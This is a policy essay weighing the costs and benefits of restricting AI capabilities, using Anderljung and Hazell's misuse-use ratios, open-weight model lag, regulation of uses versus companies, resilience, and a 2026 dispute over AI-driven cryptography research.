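Almost any measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it with two ratios.

- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. Each total is the number of cases multiplied by the average harm or benefit.

- The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches, divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. They then multiply this by how strongly the measure affects a misuse it catches, relative to a legitimate use.

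A measure does more good than harm if the product of the two ratios is above 1. (Anderljung and Hazell's prose defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but only their formula gives better-targeted measures a higher score.)

The totals should include effects on third parties. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it, so filters made email more useful for everyone. But keeping academics away from advanced models makes it harder for society to discover the models' flaws.

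Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on capabilities to be poorly targeted, because they apply before anyone knows what a user will do. Measures that limit the damage or punish the culprit can take account of what happened. Three conditions make it easier to justify restricting a capability despite this poor targeting.

1. Later measures don't work well enough. Nobody can reliably defend a city against a nuclear weapon, and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who can get one.

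2. The harm is very large. It may exceed the benefit, as with DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs, and then making the tool useless is the aim. Or it may be large in absolute terms, which justifies spending more on a precise restriction.

3. The restriction hardly affects legitimate use. An invisible mark in AI-generated images stops nobody from making them, but it helps platforms to recognise the harmful ones.

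Drug-discovery software meets the first two conditions, since it is hard to protect a population against an unknown toxin. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such software only through an interface that blocks highly toxic compounds, keeps a log and lets approved researchers bypass the block. They are more doubtful about stopping a language model from writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up information), because these can look just like marketing. An early OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. A phishing filter with those rates would have a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9, if it affected all the emails it flagged equally. It would do more harm than good whenever the benefits of the model's emails were more than about three times the harms.

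### A worked example

The same reasoning gives a simple test: restrict if

share of harm prevented × total harm > share of benefit lost × total benefit

Suppose misuse of a model does 100 units of harm and legitimate use brings 400 units of benefit. A restriction that prevents 60 percent of the harm (60 units) but loses 10 percent of the benefit (40 units) would do more good than harm. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the Value Ratio is 0.25 and the Targetedness Ratio is 6, so their product is 1.5.

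Now suppose that some of the affected people switch to another model that serves them just as well.

| Who switches | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Half the misusers | 30 | 40 | No |
| Half the misusers and half the honest users | 30 | 20 | Yes |

Whether the restriction remains worthwhile depends on whether honest users or misusers can replace the model more easily. If no honest users switch, the restriction stops being worthwhile once a third of the misusers switch. If half the honest users switch, it remains worthwhile until two-thirds of the misusers have switched. If equal shares of both groups switch, it remains worthwhile, but the net gain shrinks.

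Real cases are harder because nobody knows the totals. The 100 units of harm might stand for a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm. If the true chance were half a percent, the restriction would prevent 30 units of harm instead of 60 and would fail the test. Past incidents are little help in deciding which of two such small probabilities is right, so people who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether to restrict.

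### Who can switch more easily?

The most obvious substitute for a restricted model is an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

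The lag is longer in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

Most honest users can switch much sooner than that. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both do jobs that would take a person less than eight hours. It also listed an open model two points behind Fable 5 on a general index, at 30 percent of the price. Fable 5's score included tasks that its safeguards had passed to a weaker model, so these restrictions may have narrowed the gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. They also reported that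 the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

These figures support restricting advanced hacking skill rather than a whole model. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has plenty of alternatives, while an attacker who needs the model best at writing exploits may have to wait half a year for an alternative. But a penetration tester needs the same skill and faces the same wait, so the tester's best substitute is trusted access to the restricted model. An access programme that approves most honest testers and few criminals makes switching easier mainly for the testers.

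Other differences favour the attackers. A criminal can use an unfamiliar model without anyone's approval, while a bank may forbid its staff to send data to one. Attackers also don't always need the best model. The lag measures how long they must wait for an open model to match the newest closed one, but they don't have to wait if an older open model can already carry out the attack.

Distillation can shorten the lag. Restricting a particular skill may make it slower to distill, because answers the stronger model never gives cannot become training examples. That could be one reason open models are further behind in security, though nobody has shown it. But a developer can still copy general coding skill from unrestricted answers, and that skill carries over to hacking.

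### Does delay give defenders time?

A restriction that lasts only until an equally capable model appears elsewhere mostly delays harm. It also delays benefits, so delay alone does not favour either restricting the capability or releasing it. Delay produces a lasting gain if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

How much defenders gain from a delay depends on how fast they repair flaws. If a new model can reveal 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 10 percent of the remaining flaws every month, 729 are left after three months and about 504 after six and a half. If they repair 30 percent a month, 343 are left after three months and about 98 after six and a half. In this example, tripling the repair rate makes more difference than doubling the delay.

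Defenders may also need the restricted model to find software flaws, so withholding it from everyone would slow repairs as well as attacks. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before anyone else. This approach is easier to justify than a complete ban, provided that the selected organisations maintain software other people depend on and can ship the repairs.

Repairs may not keep up. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A few months' delay may be worth a lot to a browser maker that can update its users' machines in days, but it is worth much less to a water company that replaces its control systems once in a generation.

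### Regulating uses

Some critics think the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. A persuasive email may be advertising or fraud depending on where its link leads, and the model that wrote it may not have that information.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that one set of rules can cover systems built for one kind of decision, such as screening tenants or job applicants, because these systems raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. These uses have little in common in the risks they carry, which include unsuitable content, breaches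 of confidentiality and insecure software.

A regulator who writes one rule for a general-purpose model has to leave out the details that make each use risky. The rule must instead rely on technical properties such as size and training compute, and Wang and colleagues think the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A general-purpose model is also harder to test because it has no single task, whereas an evaluator can check a tenant-screening system against known outcomes within a defined range of inputs. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating use cases and their effects, and using technical proxies sparingly.

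Rules on use are very well targeted because they leave legitimate users alone, but they tend to take effect late. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules in places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Prohibitions there covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm", they write. They also point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it, so nobody can see them all by examining one application.

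The count describes what the laws contain and does not show that they have failed. Waiting may be acceptable when a landlord uses a biased screening tool, because the victim can complain and a court can order compensation. Waiting is a poor way to deal with a pathogen or an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to regulate the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. For example, a company that synthesises chemicals can screen an order before anyone is hurt, whichever model designed the molecule. But this works only where such a step exists, and an attacker who already has a computer and an internet connection may not need to buy anything else.

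### Regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the rules should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by a measure such as their spending on AI research instead of the compute used to train a particular model. A regulator could then require good security and internal controls across everything the company does. This approach is attractive because a company lasts longer than a model. Compute thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, and a rule that applies at a model's release doesn't cover models that the company is still testing or using internally.

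The approach works less well when capability spreads beyond those companies. A small firm that distils a large model may fall below the spending threshold, and a foreign developer may be out of reach. Regulating companies also leaves the trade-off unresolved. A well-run company with excellent security still has to decide whether to release a model that writes exploits, and its regulator has to decide whether to let it. The approach can improve these decisions, because the regulator would already know the company and its unreleased models when a new danger appeared, instead of having to start from an outside report.

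### Building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making society harder to damage, for example by repairing software or keeping backups. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when attackers have such models. Recent US policy fits that expectation. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

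Switching to another model does not weaken this kind of defence, because once a flaw is repaired, no model can be used to exploit it. Resilience can also change whether a restriction is worthwhile. If better defences halved the harm in the worked example from 100 to 50, the restriction would prevent 30 units of harm but still cause a loss of 40, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

Kapoor and colleagues' own view of how society changes suggests that defences may improve too slowly. They believe that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, which limits how quickly AI transforms the economy. This position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. But a hospital that is slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to replace vulnerable equipment, and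 attackers can strike before it does. Some harms, such as the release of a new toxin, may also be impossible to prepare for in detail.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their position is therefore compatible with a temporary restriction that comes with a plan for using the time.

### Cryptography in late 2026

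A dispute over cryptography is a test of these positions. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, no software update can repair them and users must switch to different methods. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

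According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government that they had made faster progress than they had expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

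VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said all three had paused. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering broader rules under which researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

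Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) more usefully distinguishes disclosure from discovery. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing down discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.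 The joint statement cites her view approvingly, although the people who wrote it had reportedly paused.

Disclosure, customer access and research each come out differently under the test.

The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Keeping the methods secret is fairly easy to justify. It denies them to anyone who could not have found them independently, and a bank can replace its encryption without seeing how the attack works. However, independent cryptographers cannot check the findings or tell how urgent they are.

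Both companies say they are making it harder for customers to develop attacks on widely used encryption. Few people ever need to do this, but restricting it precisely is difficult because code-breaking is largely mathematics. Someone could pose the central problem as a question in number theory without mentioning encryption, so a filter strict enough to catch a careful attacker would also obstruct mathematicians. Academic cryptographers would lose the most unless they could get trusted access.

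The pause in research is much harder to justify, although a discovery that nobody has made cannot be stolen. There is a good argument for pausing research into attacks on encryption methods that the government has already decided to replace, because further proof that these methods are weak would help defenders little but could give a thief a working attack.

However, it does nothing to stop rivals from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same lag applied to cryptography and foreign researchers kept working, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Nobody has published a measurement of the lag in cryptography, and it could be longer, particularly if the attacks need enormous computing power.

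The lead matters because replacing encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the organisations best placed to do it, plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If American researchers reached the important results in October and a rival followed 90 days later, the rival would have them in January, possibly before either company had finished and probably long before a typical hospital or local government had. An eavesdropper who stored encrypted messages years ago can also decrypt them whenever an attack becomes practical.

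Rules on use would have helped very little. Intercepting bank records is already illegal in many places, but foreign intelligence services are unlikely to be deterred, and someone who decrypts a stored message leaves no trace for the victim to find. Focusing on companies worked much better at first. Only a few firms had models this capable, officials could talk to them directly, and the findings came from unreleased models that a rule on releases would not have covered. But it also let the government restrict research without publishing any rules. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government's approach was smart.

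Resilience is the only lasting remedy, because replacing a weak method protects people no matter who finds the attack. It has already begun to work, with Google and Mozilla speeding up their moves to stronger encryption after the government's warning on 2 December. But that warning followed discoveries made with the companies' models. A general halt to such research a year earlier might have left everyone using the weak methods without knowing they were weak.

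For that reason, research on the replacements is the worst kind to pause. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures used in many post-quantum methods. It included a new quantum attack that, according to Goldwasser, would need astronomical resources to threaten the systems now in use. If the new methods have more serious weaknesses, it is far better to find them before the whole internet has moved. It is unclear from public accounts whether the NSA's request covered such work. A pause limited to the old methods could pass the test, at least until most users have moved, but one that also stopped people from testing the new methods would probably fail.
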